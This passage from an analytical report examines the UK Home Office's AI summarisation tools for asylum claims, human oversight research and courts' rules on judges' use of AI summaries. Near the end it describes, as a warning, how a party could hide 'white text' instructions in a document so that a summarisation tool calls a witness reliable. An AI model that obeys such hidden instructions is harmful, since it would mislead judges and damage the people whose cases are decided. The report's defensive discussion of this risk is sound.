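Norris said in April that specialists were continuing to test APS. By August the testing had stopped, according to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, which cites Turley. This matters even if APS did well in its pilot, because the country notes and the AI model both change. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that Azure's model versions change regularly, so a tool's output can change without anyone at the Home Office editing a prompt.

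The Home Office still does not tell applicants that AI was used in their case, as Turley confirmed in an August letter that Illingworth quotes. Norris had explained in April that the department releases no details of its processes or tools to claimants, and that the arrival of AI had not changed this. An applicant gains nothing from knowing which word processor an official uses, but she could help to correct a summary of her own interview, so the policy makes much less sense for the summary.

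The department has also been reluctant to tell the public about the tools. It refused to release the prompt behind ACS. It also refused a request for information about how it evaluated the pilots, and in June 2026 the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) upheld that refusal under exemptions for policy formulation and for information provided in confidence. Neither tool appears on the government's public register of algorithms. The Home Office says that development began before registration became mandatory and that it is completing the records retrospectively.

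### The 203 checked summaries

Most of what is known about the live tool comes from Open Rights Group's six-month investigation. Labour MP Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Green MP Carla Denyer helped by putting written questions to ministers. The group reported that specialists had checked 0.3% of the summaries that ACS produced between April and July 2026, and that the error rate was higher than in the pilot.

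According to EIN's account of the group's full briefing, the sample contained 203 summaries. Of these, 22% failed a first assessment, and 30 of the 56 that went to a second assessment failed that too. Illingworth gives the underlying counts, from a freedom of information reply, as 139 passes and 45 failures. The two accounts agree on the failure rate, since 45 is 22% of 203, but the counts leave 19 summaries unexplained. If all 19 had failed, the rate would be 32%.

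In the reply that Illingworth quotes, the Home Office says that a summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for consistency, so a summary can fail without being false. Relevance, one of the form's five criteria, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a summary cannot fail because of a low relevance score alone.

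So the 22% failure rate includes accurate but useless summaries, and it may exclude summaries with serious omissions. A fluent, consistent summary that leaves out the Ethiopian calendar could pass, unless a specialist decided that the omission made it useless for getting to know the case. The Home Office must have the relevance scores, since its specialists fill them in. Publishing them would give readers a better idea of the risk to applicants than the failure rate does.

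If the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the margin of error for the first assessment is:

*1.96 × √(0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 203) ≈ 0.057*

The true failure rate would then probably be between 16% and 28%. The 30 summaries that failed twice are 15% of the sample, and the true rate of double failures would probably be between about 10% and 20%. These ranges don't apply if the department chose the sample in some other way, such as by concentrating on long or difficult interviews.

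Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, as Open Rights Group says. For the first assessment, the gap is too large to be chance. Chance is harder to rule out for summaries that failed twice, because the range starts at 10% and the pilot figure also has a margin of error. More importantly, the specialists were measuring different things. In the pilot they removed summaries with missing information, whereas in the live checks a summary can fail for being useless but not for missing information alone. The higher rates therefore do not show that ACS got worse after its launch. However, the live checks found that summaries often fell below the department's own standard, even though the department had considered the tool ready for every caseworker.

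The 0.3% is less certain than the 22% because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries ACS produced. The 0.3% rests on an estimate of 70,000 cases, or four months at an average of 17,515 a month. That estimate is probably too high. ACS started on 27 April, so the period was closer to three months. *Großbritannien*, an article in the Austrian magazine ZurZeit, reports about 82,100 asylum claims in 2025, or fewer than 7,000 a month. If ACS summarised one interview for each new claim, it produced about 20,000 summaries in three months, and the specialists checked 1% of them.

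The difference hardly affects the estimate of the failure rate, because a random sample of 203 is about as informative about 70,000 summaries as about 20,000, but it does affect how many mistakes are caught. In the pilot, specialists stopped the faulty summaries they found before officials could read them. In live use, at least 99% of summaries reached officials without that check. At a failure rate of 22%, between about 4,500 and 15,500 substandard summaries would have gone to officials in those months, while the inbox received seven reports. Some officials must have noticed a poor summary and read the transcript instead without reporting the problem, but nobody knows how many.

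The 203 checks are a thin form of quality assurance, so Open Rights Group goes too far in finding that ACS summaries have none. The group also found that the monthly average of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision had grown by 29%. These figures make it hard to claim that ACS has sped up the system, but they don't show that ACS slowed it down. The department has been losing staff quickly, which could easily outweigh a saving of 23 minutes a case.

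### A refusal based on a missing country note

In one reported case, the Home Office refused asylum to a Moroccan woman who had fled a forced child marriage and a violent husband. The refusal cited a country policy and information note that nobody could find. A First-tier Tribunal judge also relied on the note when rejecting her appeal, according to Human Trafficking Search's *UK Home Office used “AI-hallucinated” evidence to deny asylum*, which draws on the Guardian's reporting. She then appealed again.

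The headline attributes the note to AI, but no one has established that either of the department's tools produced it. ACS is an unlikely source because it works from the interview transcript. APS is more plausible because it writes text about these notes. An official could also have used an ordinary chatbot, or made the mistake without any software.

A ban on ACS and APS alone might push some officials towards chatbots, which the Home Office monitors even less. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI), who inspects the department's immigration work, examined asylum casework between June and December 2025. ZurZeit quotes the inspector, John Tuckett, as reporting evidence of improper use of Copilot and ChatGPT in decision letters and interviews. Neither is an approved summarisation tool with a feedback inbox and a sample of checked outputs.

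Whatever produced the reference, the usual safeguard should have caught it, because an official who tried to open the note would have found that it did not exist. The first appeal should also have caught it but did not.

### Inspection and the Home Office's replies

ICIBI's *An inspection of asylum casework*, published in June 2026, covered training, supervision and quality assurance. The inspector found that decision-making had declined to an "unacceptable level" while the department cleared its backlog, according to EIN's *Five reports by independent immigration inspector published*. The inspection ended before ACS went live, so the report describes the office that later received the summaries but not the summaries' effects.

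*The UK Home Office Asylum Machine Is Moving Faster*, a hostile blog post by therandomarchivist, gives more of the inspector's figures. About 84% of decision-makers surveyed in July 2025 said that senior managers put quantity before quality, and the department raised its productivity targets that month. Decision-makers were leaving at an annual rate of 42%, typically after about 11 months. The target was for 75% of decisions to reach the two higher quality bands, but 54% did, or 62% by the Home Office's count.

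These figures make it harder to rely on the assurance that officials read everything. An experienced official with time to spare will probably go back to the transcript when a summary looks incomplete, but a new official who is behind on her targets has good reason not to and is less likely to notice that something is missing. The figures also make the pilot's result on quality less reassuring, since a tool can leave quality unchanged where many decisions are already poor.

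Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools, commission an independent audit and ask the inspector to examine them. As of October 2026, nobody had independently inspected the tools, and the department had no plans for an audit because, it said, they were "still in early deployment and iteration". Tools at that stage can be expected to have faults, which is a reason to check them. No court is known to have ruled on either tool, although the barristers suggested grounds for a challenge in their March opinion.

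The Home Office has given its critics much the same answer throughout. "AI will not decide asylum claims," a spokesperson said in response to the opinion, according to Newswav's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful*. In late October, after another Open Rights Group report, the department repeated that trained specialists make the decisions and said it regularly evaluates the tools and plans to publish updated results, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*.

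## Which human oversight arrangements are recommended, and whether they work

When the Home Office answers that trained specialists make the decisions, it is relying on them to notice when a summary is wrong. Most policies on AI in government rely on someone in a similar role. The policies call this human oversight, a term that covers all the ways people monitor, check, correct or stop an AI system.

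### The reviewer in Article 14

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

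Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 of the AI Act is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one it names. They think the duty to address it should not fall on the provider, or at least not on the provider alone. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but tiredness, workload and time pressure also cause automation bias, and the organisation using the tool controls most of those.

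Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 of the EU AI Act demands effective oversight, providers should have to take measures that make automation bias less likely. Organisations that use the tools should share this duty as far as they control the causes of the bias. This reading is stricter than one under which a provider could comply by printing a warning, such as "Check this summary against the interview", at the top of every page. The warning would not give an official with four interviews to read any more time to check them.

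Even on the strict reading, Article 14 may not cover many summarisation tools. It applies only to high-risk systems, so a provider that successfully classes its tool as preparatory has no duty to design it for oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier regard this exemption as a gap in protection because people can rely too heavily on a tool that only supports them.

British councils have a similar ideal but no equivalent statute. In its guide to automated decisions, produced with Shoosmiths, the London Office of Technology and Innovation uses the phrase "humans in the lead" instead of "humans in the loop", meaning that somebody must always be able to control the process, explain what happened and answer to residents. Explaining is the hard part with a generative summary, because the official can show that it omits page 42 but not why.

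### Green's objection and the replies

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that they share two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot reliably do the oversight the policies require. Second, by assuming that they can, the policies make flawed tools look acceptable and help agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm those tools cause.

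The Home Office's handling of ACS fits the second criticism well. The department justifies not telling applicants about the tool by pointing to the rule that officials must review the full transcript. It is therefore using one safeguard, which has not been measured, as a reason to withhold another.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) agree with Green in *Humanwashing*. The title, modelled on "greenwashing", refers to using phrases like "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe. They cite a review of more than 100 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. Performance fell in decision tasks but rose in creative ones.

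This is weaker support than it first appears, because a person with a tool can do worse than the tool alone and still do better than the person alone. Nobody at the Home Office proposes to let a language model decide asylum claims alone. The review also found gains where the AI alone was no better than people. Its findings are hard to apply to summaries, because writing a summary is a creative task and deciding the claim is not.

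Green proposes "institutional oversight". Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if it was approved. For ACS, the Home Office would have had to test officials with unscreened summaries, including some that lacked a material fact, and publish the results before April 2026.

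One reply is that Green's evidence comes from scores and recommendations. An official who receives a risk score often has little to compare it with, but an official who receives a summary also has the transcript and can search it for the knife that the tool invented. This reply is much less convincing for omissions, because the official has no reason to search for an explanation she does not know exists.

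Another reply is that oversight fails because organisations design it badly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers. People in the real-time layer check individual outputs, people in the systemic layer look for patterns and repair the tool, and people in the compliance layer enforce the rules. To notice a problem, an overseer must have access to the relevant information, spot it and interpret it correctly. To act on the problem, she needs authority, skill and an intervention that is practical in the time available.

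These conditions explain quite well what goes wrong with page 42. The official has access to the page, but nothing in the summary draws her attention to it. If she finds it, she can correct her own case. But only someone who compares many summaries with their transcripts can discover that the tool regularly drops explanations.

Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave the work to the other. The template can therefore expose a bad design on paper, but the four cases don't show that offices using it make fewer mistakes, and none involved a summarisation tool.

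Laux and Ruschemeier also accept much of Green's argument. They suggest that the technical standards for the AI Act should refer to current research on automation bias, and that testing each oversight arrangement for this bias might be the "gold standard". However, they doubt that legislators would require such expensive testing for every high-risk system.

Green and his critics mostly agree that an organisation should not assume its reviewers are effective. They disagree more about public approval. Requiring it would force an agency to produce evidence before anyone is harmed, but the process would be slow, and a supplier may update its model several times before a council can hold a second consultation. A public body that approves a tool also cannot find the missing page in one applicant's file. Somebody still has to check the files, so it is important to know how much a check achieves.

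### How many errors survive a check

A simple formula gives the share of summaries that still mislead the official after she has had a chance to check them:

*surviving errors = error rate × (1 − chance of checking × chance of detection)*

The chance of checking is the chance that the decision-maker looks at the part of the source material that would reveal the error, and the chance of detection is the chance that she notices it once she looks.

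Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of summaries contain an error that could change the decision. Suppose also that officials check the relevant passage half the time, and that when they do, they notice the error 60% of the time.

*0.10 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.07*

Out of 1,000 summaries, 100 contain such an error and 70 of those errors survive. If officials checked every time, 40 would survive. If the department instead halved the tool's error rate without changing how officials check, 35 would survive. A department that only requires review is assuming that officials check nearly every summary and catch nearly every error when they do.

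The formula treats checking as unrelated to error. But officials may look harder at a summary that seems odd, and so catch more errors. They may also trust a summary because it reads well, even if it is wrong.

Checking a summary in full takes a long time. In the Home Office's pilot, officials without ACS took about 72 minutes over a transcript. If an official needs three minutes for the summary and then reads the interview as slowly as before, she spends 75 minutes, three more than without the tool. If knowing the outline lets her read 10% faster, she saves about four minutes overall. The barristers who advised Open Rights Group raised this problem, and supporters of the tools could use the same arithmetic to argue that safeguards cancel the benefit.

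Whether human oversight works depends on which safeguards a department chooses. The table separates measures that someone has tried on machine-written summaries from those supported by research into other tools or by argument. Some trials did not show that the measure worked. Someone may well have tried the measures in the last column too, but the case for them here does not rely on such trials.

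| Stage | Tried on summaries | Recommended on other grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Counting errors on real files; swapping personal details to test for bias | Comparison with non-AI options; impact assessment |
| In the tool | Different prompts; less random word choice | Links to the source; quotation; marked uncertainty; neutral wording |
| For the official | | Source material first; time to check; training; authority to disregard the tool |
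| For the organisation | Specialists screening every summary; sampling live summaries | Planted errors; logs; monitoring outcomes by group; power to suspend |
| For the person affected | | Notice; a copy; a chance to correct it |

### Before a department adopts a tool

Testing a tool on real files reduces the number of errors that officials have to catch, because the department can fix or reject the tool. The department first needs to decide what to compare the tool with. The government's AI unit, which the barristers quote, asks whether the right comparison is an expert or an average worker. If an expert's summary is defined as perfect, no tool can beat it.

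Summaries of case files are probably best compared with what officials notice now under an ordinary workload. The barristers argue that quality should be judged by how well the tools identify and summarise the material facts. A department could take 200 decided claims, have two officials mark the facts that mattered in each, and count the summaries that included all of those facts.

If each official spent three hours on each file, this would take 1,200 hours. If ACS does save 23 minutes a case, the Home Office would recover that time after about 3,100 cases, or roughly two weeks of new claims at the 2025 rate. A small council would take years to recover the time and would do better to share the work with other councils that use the same product.

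Tests for bias can be much cheaper. Rickman's method of swapping the gender in care records showed a difference in bias between two models, so a council could use it to compare products before buying one. An asylum office could swap nationalities in the same way, though it would have to keep the rest of the account plausible.

None of this tests the officials, who are half of Green's concern. Testing them requires a trial in which they decide old cases using faulty summaries, which the Home Office's pilot did not include. Such a trial takes staff time but need not affect any live claim.

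Comparing the tool with a non-AI option helps avoid accepting the risks of generated text when something simpler would do. The barristers found no public information that the Home Office had considered an alternative. An index of the pages where each subject comes up cannot add a false detail, such as a knife, but it can miss a passage and would leave the official with more to read. A pilot could settle whether an index would be enough by giving one group of officials the summaries, another the index and a third neither.

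An impact assessment costs less than any of these tests but provides weaker evidence. It makes a department write down who could be harmed and what it plans to do about it. If the department publishes the assessment before launch, outsiders can point out what it has missed. But a department can fill in Canada's questionnaire, for example, without opening any case files.

### In the summary itself

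Linking each sentence to its source passage makes checking quicker, so officials are more likely to do it. The DBS tool has such links, but ACS lacked them in its pilot. These links mainly help officials catch false statements.

The figures in this example are invented, except the 72 minutes for the interview. Out of 1,000 cases, 50 have a summary that contains a false statement that matters, and another 50 have one that omits a fact that matters. Each summary has 25 sentences, and the official needs half a minute to follow each link. By following the links, she catches 90% of the false statements but none of the omissions. When she reads pages of the interview itself, she notices 80% of the errors those pages could reveal. Half of the omitted facts are in the ten pages most relevant to the decision.

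| What the official does | Minutes per case | False statements that survive | Omissions that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the summary only | 3 | 50 | 50 |
| Follows every link | 15.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Follows every link and reads the ten key pages | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Reads the summary and the whole interview | 75 | 10 | 10 |

With the links and the ten pages, she saves 42 minutes compared with using no tool. Targeted checks can therefore preserve more than half of the time saved, so safeguards do not always cancel the benefit. But she misses three times as many omissions as she would after a full reading, which may be tolerable for the minutes of a meeting but is very hard to defend for an asylum refusal.

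A department could require officials to read everything only when they are inclined to refuse. If that happened in 40% of cases, and the official then read the remaining 40 pages, the average time per case would be about 53 minutes, which still saves 19 minutes. This would relax the Home Office's current rule that officials read everything in every case. It also has a psychological drawback, because the official would already be leaning towards refusal when she reached page 42.

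The design of the link matters too. The second date is on page 41 and the explanation is on page 42. If the link opens the transcript at page 41, the official may read on and find the calendar, but she won't if the link shows only the sentence with the date. A tool with links could also list the pages that no sentence cites, although that list would probably be long for a 25-sentence summary of a 50-page transcript.

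Quoting the transcript prevents errors such as "I think he was a policeman" becoming "he was a policeman". It also lets ordinary software, without a language model, check that the quoted words appear in the transcript. The software cannot confirm that the tool quoted the right passage, however, and a quotation may make a misleading selection seem more authoritative. Quotation also makes summaries longer and sometimes clumsier.

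A summary can mark uncertainty by preserving the applicant's own doubts or by showing where the software may be wrong, for example by highlighting a village name transcribed from unclear audio. Gaube and colleagues include valid confidence estimates among the information that overseers need. Valid estimates are hard to produce, because a model's output can be worded confidently even when it is false. People also learn to ignore highlights when there are too many.

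Developers can try to keep evaluative language out of summaries by instructing the tool to report what the applicant said and leave judgements to the official. This takes little effort and stops a word like "inconsistent" from influencing how the official reads the rest of the page. But instructions sometimes backfire, as an instruction to avoid inaccuracies did with ChatGPT-4o, so a department should test each prompt change on old files. It can also search the finished summaries for words such as "inconsistent", "vague" and "claims".

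### For the official who reads it

The most reliable way to stop a summary from shaping the official's first impression is to show it to her only after she has read the interview. Green discusses a similar arrangement for algorithms that give advice, in which people decide before they see the output. But a summary shown this late saves the official no reading time.

The tool could still be useful to an official who reads the interview first and then spends three minutes on the summary. She gets a second chance to notice what she overlooked, and she is well placed to see what the tool left out. This would improve decisions without making them faster, so a department that bought the tool to clear a backlog may not want to use it this way.

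Checking also takes time, which managers have to provide. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that had graded students' answers. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they learned the system's strengths and weaknesses and concentrated on borderline cases.

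These were small workshops about how people experience the work, so they cannot show which approach catches the most errors. They suggest that "check everything" is a poor instruction when people don't have time to follow it. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can undermine oversight by rewarding people who accept outputs quickly. In July 2025, the Home Office raised its targets and gave APS to every asylum decision-maker.

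Nearly every policy includes training, but training alone is probably one of the weaker measures. Green doubts that it overcomes the problem, and Laux and Ruschemeier distinguish being aware of a bias from being less subject to it. A session on a tool's known faults should help more than a general warning about AI. An official who is told "This tool often leaves out the applicant's explanation of a contradiction" knows what to look for, but someone must first have tested the tool and found that fault. Asylum decision-makers leave so quickly that the department would have to keep repeating the course.

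Providers might also overdo their warnings. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that Article 14 gives them a reason to encourage distrust, because it mentions only the danger of relying on a system too much. For summaries, the main harm from such distrust is probably lost time.

Finally, the official needs authority to disregard the summary without asking permission. A manager can grant this easily, but Faas and colleagues cite an account of oversight in which the power to intervene is only one of four requirements. The overseer must also know enough to recognise a risk, be in control of her own actions (not exhausted, for example), and want to do the job properly. The authority to spend 72 minutes on the transcript may therefore not help the applicant if the official is tired at the end of a long day.

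### For the organisation that runs it

An organisation can estimate how often its tool fails by checking a random sample of summaries. This does not correct errors outside the sample, and a small sample can easily miss rare faults. If a tool drops a decisive fact in 1% of cases, a sample of 203 summaries, the number the Home Office checked, has a 13% chance of containing no such case (0.99 to the power of 203). With 300 summaries, the chance falls to 5%. Comparing each of the 300 with its transcript might take 75 minutes, or 375 hours in total, which is manageable for a national department.

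Sampling measures how well the tool performs, and an organisation can measure how well officials catch its errors by planting some. It adds old cases to their work, each with a known fault in the summary, and counts how many faults they report. If it plants 100 and they report 30, the chance that an official checks a summary times the chance that checking reveals the fault is 30%, and the organisation can use that figure in the formula. Airports do something similar when they show baggage screeners pictures of weapons that are not in the bag.

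Testing staff with planted errors has drawbacks. The organisation must make sure that no planted case leads to a real decision, and staff may resent being tested or check more carefully when they suspect a test. Still, it seems one of the most informative tests available to a department whose main assurance is that officials read everything.

Logs cover every case but provide weaker evidence. The barristers recommend an audit trail that records each step of the decision, together with technical measures that make officials view the source material. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could check the time stamps of decisions for signs that people were not paying attention. If the log shows that an official had a 50-page interview open for only two minutes, she did not read it.

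If the log shows that an official had a document open for 70 minutes, she may have read it or been away from her desk. Officials who know about the log can also scroll through a document without reading it. They may reasonably object to software that times their reading, especially if managers use the log to push them to work faster. An organisation could limit that use by reserving the logs for audits and disputed cases.

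Monitoring outcomes by group can reveal harm that nobody would see in a single file. Suppose refusals of Eritrean applicants rise after a department introduces a tool, and more of those refusals are overturned on appeal. The tool may be summarising their accounts badly, but the cause may also lie elsewhere, because the mix of claims changes and appeals take a long time. The appeal figures also leave out people who do not appeal. A department would learn more by introducing the tool in some offices before others and comparing their outcomes.

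The ICO recommends that organisations making solely automated decisions track how often human reviewers change a decision that someone has challenged, since frequent changes may indicate a fault in the system. Infrequent changes may mean either that the decisions are sound or that the reviewers are deferring to the system.

This monitoring is of little use unless somebody can suspend the tool. The organisation should name that person and set the threshold in advance, for example that the tool stops if more than 2% of sampled summaries omit a decisive fact. Otherwise it can decide after every bad result that suspension isn't justified. ACS stayed in use after 22% of the checked summaries had failed their first assessment. Suspension becomes harder if the office has cut staff or raised targets on the assumption that the tool will always be available, so the named person can realistically suspend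 it only while staff have time to work without it.

### For the person the summary describes

The asylum applicant knows that she explained the two dates. If the Home Office sent her the summary before it decided, she could see within minutes that the explanation was missing, while an official would need a full reading to find the omission. Of the measures here, this one is the most directly suited to catching omissions. For it to work, she needs to know about the tool, have a copy of the summary, and have time to correct it.

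The applicant's check comes on top of the official's. As an invented example, suppose that 70 errors in 1,000 summaries would survive the official's check, that 60% of applicants read their summary, and that those who do notice half of the errors. Then 49 errors would survive both checks (70 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5)). This average would hide large differences, because an applicant with a lawyer and good English would catch far more errors than one with neither.

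The office would have to translate the summary or pay for someone to explain it, wait for a reply and handle disputes over wording. Some applicants might use the opportunity to improve their account. An official can deal with that by comparing the correction with the transcript, and the applicant will usually have told her which page to check. The barristers add that showing applicants the output before the decision would let outsiders judge how accurate the tools are.

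Rights that apply only after a decision are a weaker safeguard than oversight beforehand. Under the ICO's draft guidance, someone subject to a solely automated decision can ask for a person to review it, and that person must be able to change it. Spot checks do not satisfy this right, because the organisation starts them, not the person affected. The guidance also expects the reviewer to have all the original facts and any new evidence the person provides. Reviewers of decisions based on summaries need the same material, because a reviewer who receives only the summary will miss anything it left out.

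Organisations cannot always notify the person a summary is about. The police cannot send a suspect the summary of an ongoing investigation, and the DBS may have good reasons not to alert someone it has only begun to look into. In such cases, nobody outside the office can catch an omission, so the organisation has to compensate by checking larger samples and reading the sources more fully.

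## Rules for judges who use AI summaries

Some courts tell judges to check what AI produces and also limit the tasks they may use it for. On the asylum applicant's appeal, for example, a judge might be allowed to use AI to find every mention of the attack but not to assess whether the applicant's dates are consistent.

Judges largely write these rules themselves. Felsky and Eltis (2024) argue in *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* that Parliament cannot let an outside state agency oversee how independent courts use AI. They prepared the guidelines for the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges. They treat Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making as a rule for government agencies. A judge's use of an AI summary therefore falls under whatever rules the courts have written, rather than the Directive that covers a benefits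 officer's use of one.

### What judges may have summarised

The Council's 2024 guidelines barred judges from delegating decisions to a clerk, an assistant or a computer program. They encouraged judges to use some kinds of help, such as speech recognition for dictation, but had no specific rule on summarising case law, arguments or evidence. Felsky and Eltis warned that people may trust AI too much because it can seem infallible. They told judges to verify its output as far as possible, but acknowledged in a footnote that this may become impossible as models develop.

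The Council replaced these guidelines on 20 October 2026. Droit-inc's *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* (2026) reports that the new edition sorts judges' uses of AI into three categories. Permitted uses include summaries that the judge then checks, and chronologies built from undisputed facts. Using AI to look for inconsistencies in the evidence is high-risk, so judges must verify the results independently. Judges may not use AI to assess credibility or to settle questions of fact or law.

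In the asylum example, these categories would allow a judge to have AI summarise what the applicant said. They would require independent verification of a summary with a heading for inconsistencies, and would forbid the line "Credibility: low". A chronology could not include the year of the attack if the Home Office disputed it.

In Droit-inc's account, however, the permission for summaries does not distinguish between case law, arguments and evidence. Salyzyn (2026), in *Summarize This?*, credited the Council with thoughtful engagement, but thought the guidelines' treatment of summaries needed a separate column. The distinction matters because some errors are much easier to catch than others. If a summary misstates a precedent, anyone can check the public judgment, and the lawyers on both sides may well know it. An error about the explanation on page 42 is harder to catch because that explanation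 exists only in this applicant's file.

Quebec's courts are stricter. They issued joint guidelines on 4 September 2026, some months after the newspaper La Presse reported that a judge's decision cited nonexistent cases. According to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026), judges may use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, do some administrative work, and locate information within specified sources. They may not use it if the purpose or effect is to interpret disputed facts or "the relevance of facts".

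Read literally, those words probably rule out most summaries of disputed evidence, because choosing what to include means deciding what is relevant. A judge could still search the transcript for "attack" and read the pages that come up. Some Quebec judges must now follow both sets of rules, because the Council's guidelines also cover the province's Superior Court and Court of Appeal. A cautious judge there would avoid summaries of evidence, since the Quebec guidelines recommend not using AI when in doubt.

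In Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), the lawyer Dmitry Shniger objects that the Quebec framework lists prohibitions without showing judges how to use the technology properly. He has a point, but the courts wrote the rules when judges had no approved, secure tool. The Superior Court of Quebec's *Artificial intelligence governance framework* takes a more practical approach for a pilot, which it limits to tasks identified in advance.

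England and Wales rely much more on the judge who reads the summary. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) lists summarising large bodies of text as a potentially useful task and does not restrict which texts may be summarised. Judges must check the summary's accuracy, and they "must always read the underlying documents". This is essentially the Home Office's rule for asylum officials, and it has the same weakness, because a judge who follows it saves little time.

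The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) on 9 October. A judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, according to *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026). Judges may use only approved tools, and a steering group under the lead judge for AI considers new products and pilots. AI must also not "displace judicial reasoning, analysis or discretion", as quoted in Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026).

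| Rules | Case law | Parties' arguments | Evidence | Required check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Canada, 2024** | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | Verify as far as possible |
| **Canada, 2026** | Apparently permitted | Apparently permitted | Apparently permitted, but finding inconsistencies is high-risk | Check every summary |
| **Quebec, 2026** | Search permitted, summaries doubtful | Search permitted, summaries doubtful | Search permitted, summaries probably banned if the facts are disputed | Verify independently |
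| **England and Wales** | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Check accuracy and read the underlying documents |

None of these rules clearly gives the parties a right to know about a summary. In England and Wales, judges generally do not have to describe their preparatory work. Canada's new guidelines require courts to be open about the systems they deploy, but individual judges generally do not have to disclose their use of AI. CFJC Today mentions no duty of disclosure in Quebec. This follows tradition, since judges have never had to show the parties a clerk's memo. But it means the applicant cannot correct the judge's summary, just as she could not correct the official's.

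The guidance for England and Wales also warns judges about "white text", which is invisible to people but not to software. A party could manipulate a summary by using white text to hide an instruction that tells the tool to describe a witness as reliable. A judge who read the original document might still notice that the summary didn't match the evidence.

### Copilot in the immigration tribunals

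UK immigration judges have official approval to use a restricted version of Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to prepare hearings and write decisions. According to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*, the training materials encourage judges to generate case outlines, indexes of the parties' evidence, and summaries of the bundle (the file of documents for the hearing) with a timeline of events. Copilot can also list the issues in dispute and use the list to fill in a decision template.

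Lord Justice Dingemans, the senior president of tribunals, says in a training video that judges arrive at hearings better prepared because the work is already done. The tribunals also face a record backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals, nearly twice as many as a year earlier. Judges must deliver decisions within two weeks of a hearing. AI experts and barristers, however, say that current models are unreliable and need close monitoring.

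HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), which runs the courts, described the tool differently from the training materials. It said the tool focuses on transcribing decisions that judges dictate, and does not contribute to analysing or balancing the evidence. HMCTS may have been describing a separate transcription tool, which the government was also testing. But its answer doesn't address the concern about summaries that judges read before the hearing.

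Judges can also use Copilot to check whether a draft decision covers everything raised in the evidence and submissions. This could help the asylum applicant, because the tool might flag that the draft relies on her two dates and ignores the calendar. The check would be much less effective if the judge gave Copilot an earlier summary instead of the interview, since the summary might also leave out what is on page 42.

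Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* reports that Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, uploads a judgment to the judiciary's secure chatbot once he has finished writing it and asks the chatbot to look for inconsistencies. He says it isn't always right. This order is safer because he has already formed his own view, so the output cannot anchor him the way a summary read before the hearing could.

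### When a list of issues becomes analysis

Immigration judges are told not to use AI for analysis, so the scope of the rule depends on what counts as analysis. One way to test a task is to ask whether two competent lawyers with the same file would produce nearly the same result. They would when indexing the documents, and mostly would when putting agreed dates in order. Their summaries of a 50-page interview would differ more, because one might include a detail, such as the calendar, that the other left out.

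Their lists of disputed issues could differ even more. Consider two ways to describe the same dispute:

- "Whether the appellant is credible, given that she gave different years for the attack"
- "Whether the Ethiopian calendar explains the two years the appellant gave"

Both are accurate, but the judge would learn only from the second that there is an explanation. The lawyers could also disagree about what belongs on the list. If the Home Office argues in a single sentence that the applicant could live safely in another city, one lawyer might list this as an issue, while the other might treat it as an afterthought. If Copilot leaves it out, the template has no heading for it, and the judge may not ask about it at the hearing.

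Drawing up the list involves analysis, even if the tool proposes no answers. This does not justify banning such lists, because a judge could send the list to both sides before the hearing and ask what is wrong with it. The parties know the case and have opposing interests, so they would probably catch most omissions that matter.

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, wants witnesses of fact to declare that AI has neither generated nor influenced the substantive content of their statements. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents*, influence can include affecting which content goes into the statement. If the proposal is adopted, a witness could not let AI choose which events to emphasise, but the judge could read a summary in which AI had made that choice. The situations differ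 because a witness statement is evidence, while a judge can check a summary against the original, but this helps only if the judge does so.

The ban on displacing judicial analysis may also allow more than it seems to. In June 2026 the government announced a trial of AI that would "analyse case material" for Crown Court judges, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*. The position statement's wording allows the argument that such software assists the judge's analysis without displacing it, but Quebec's ban on using AI to analyse facts does not.

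### The pilots in Los Angeles and Riverside

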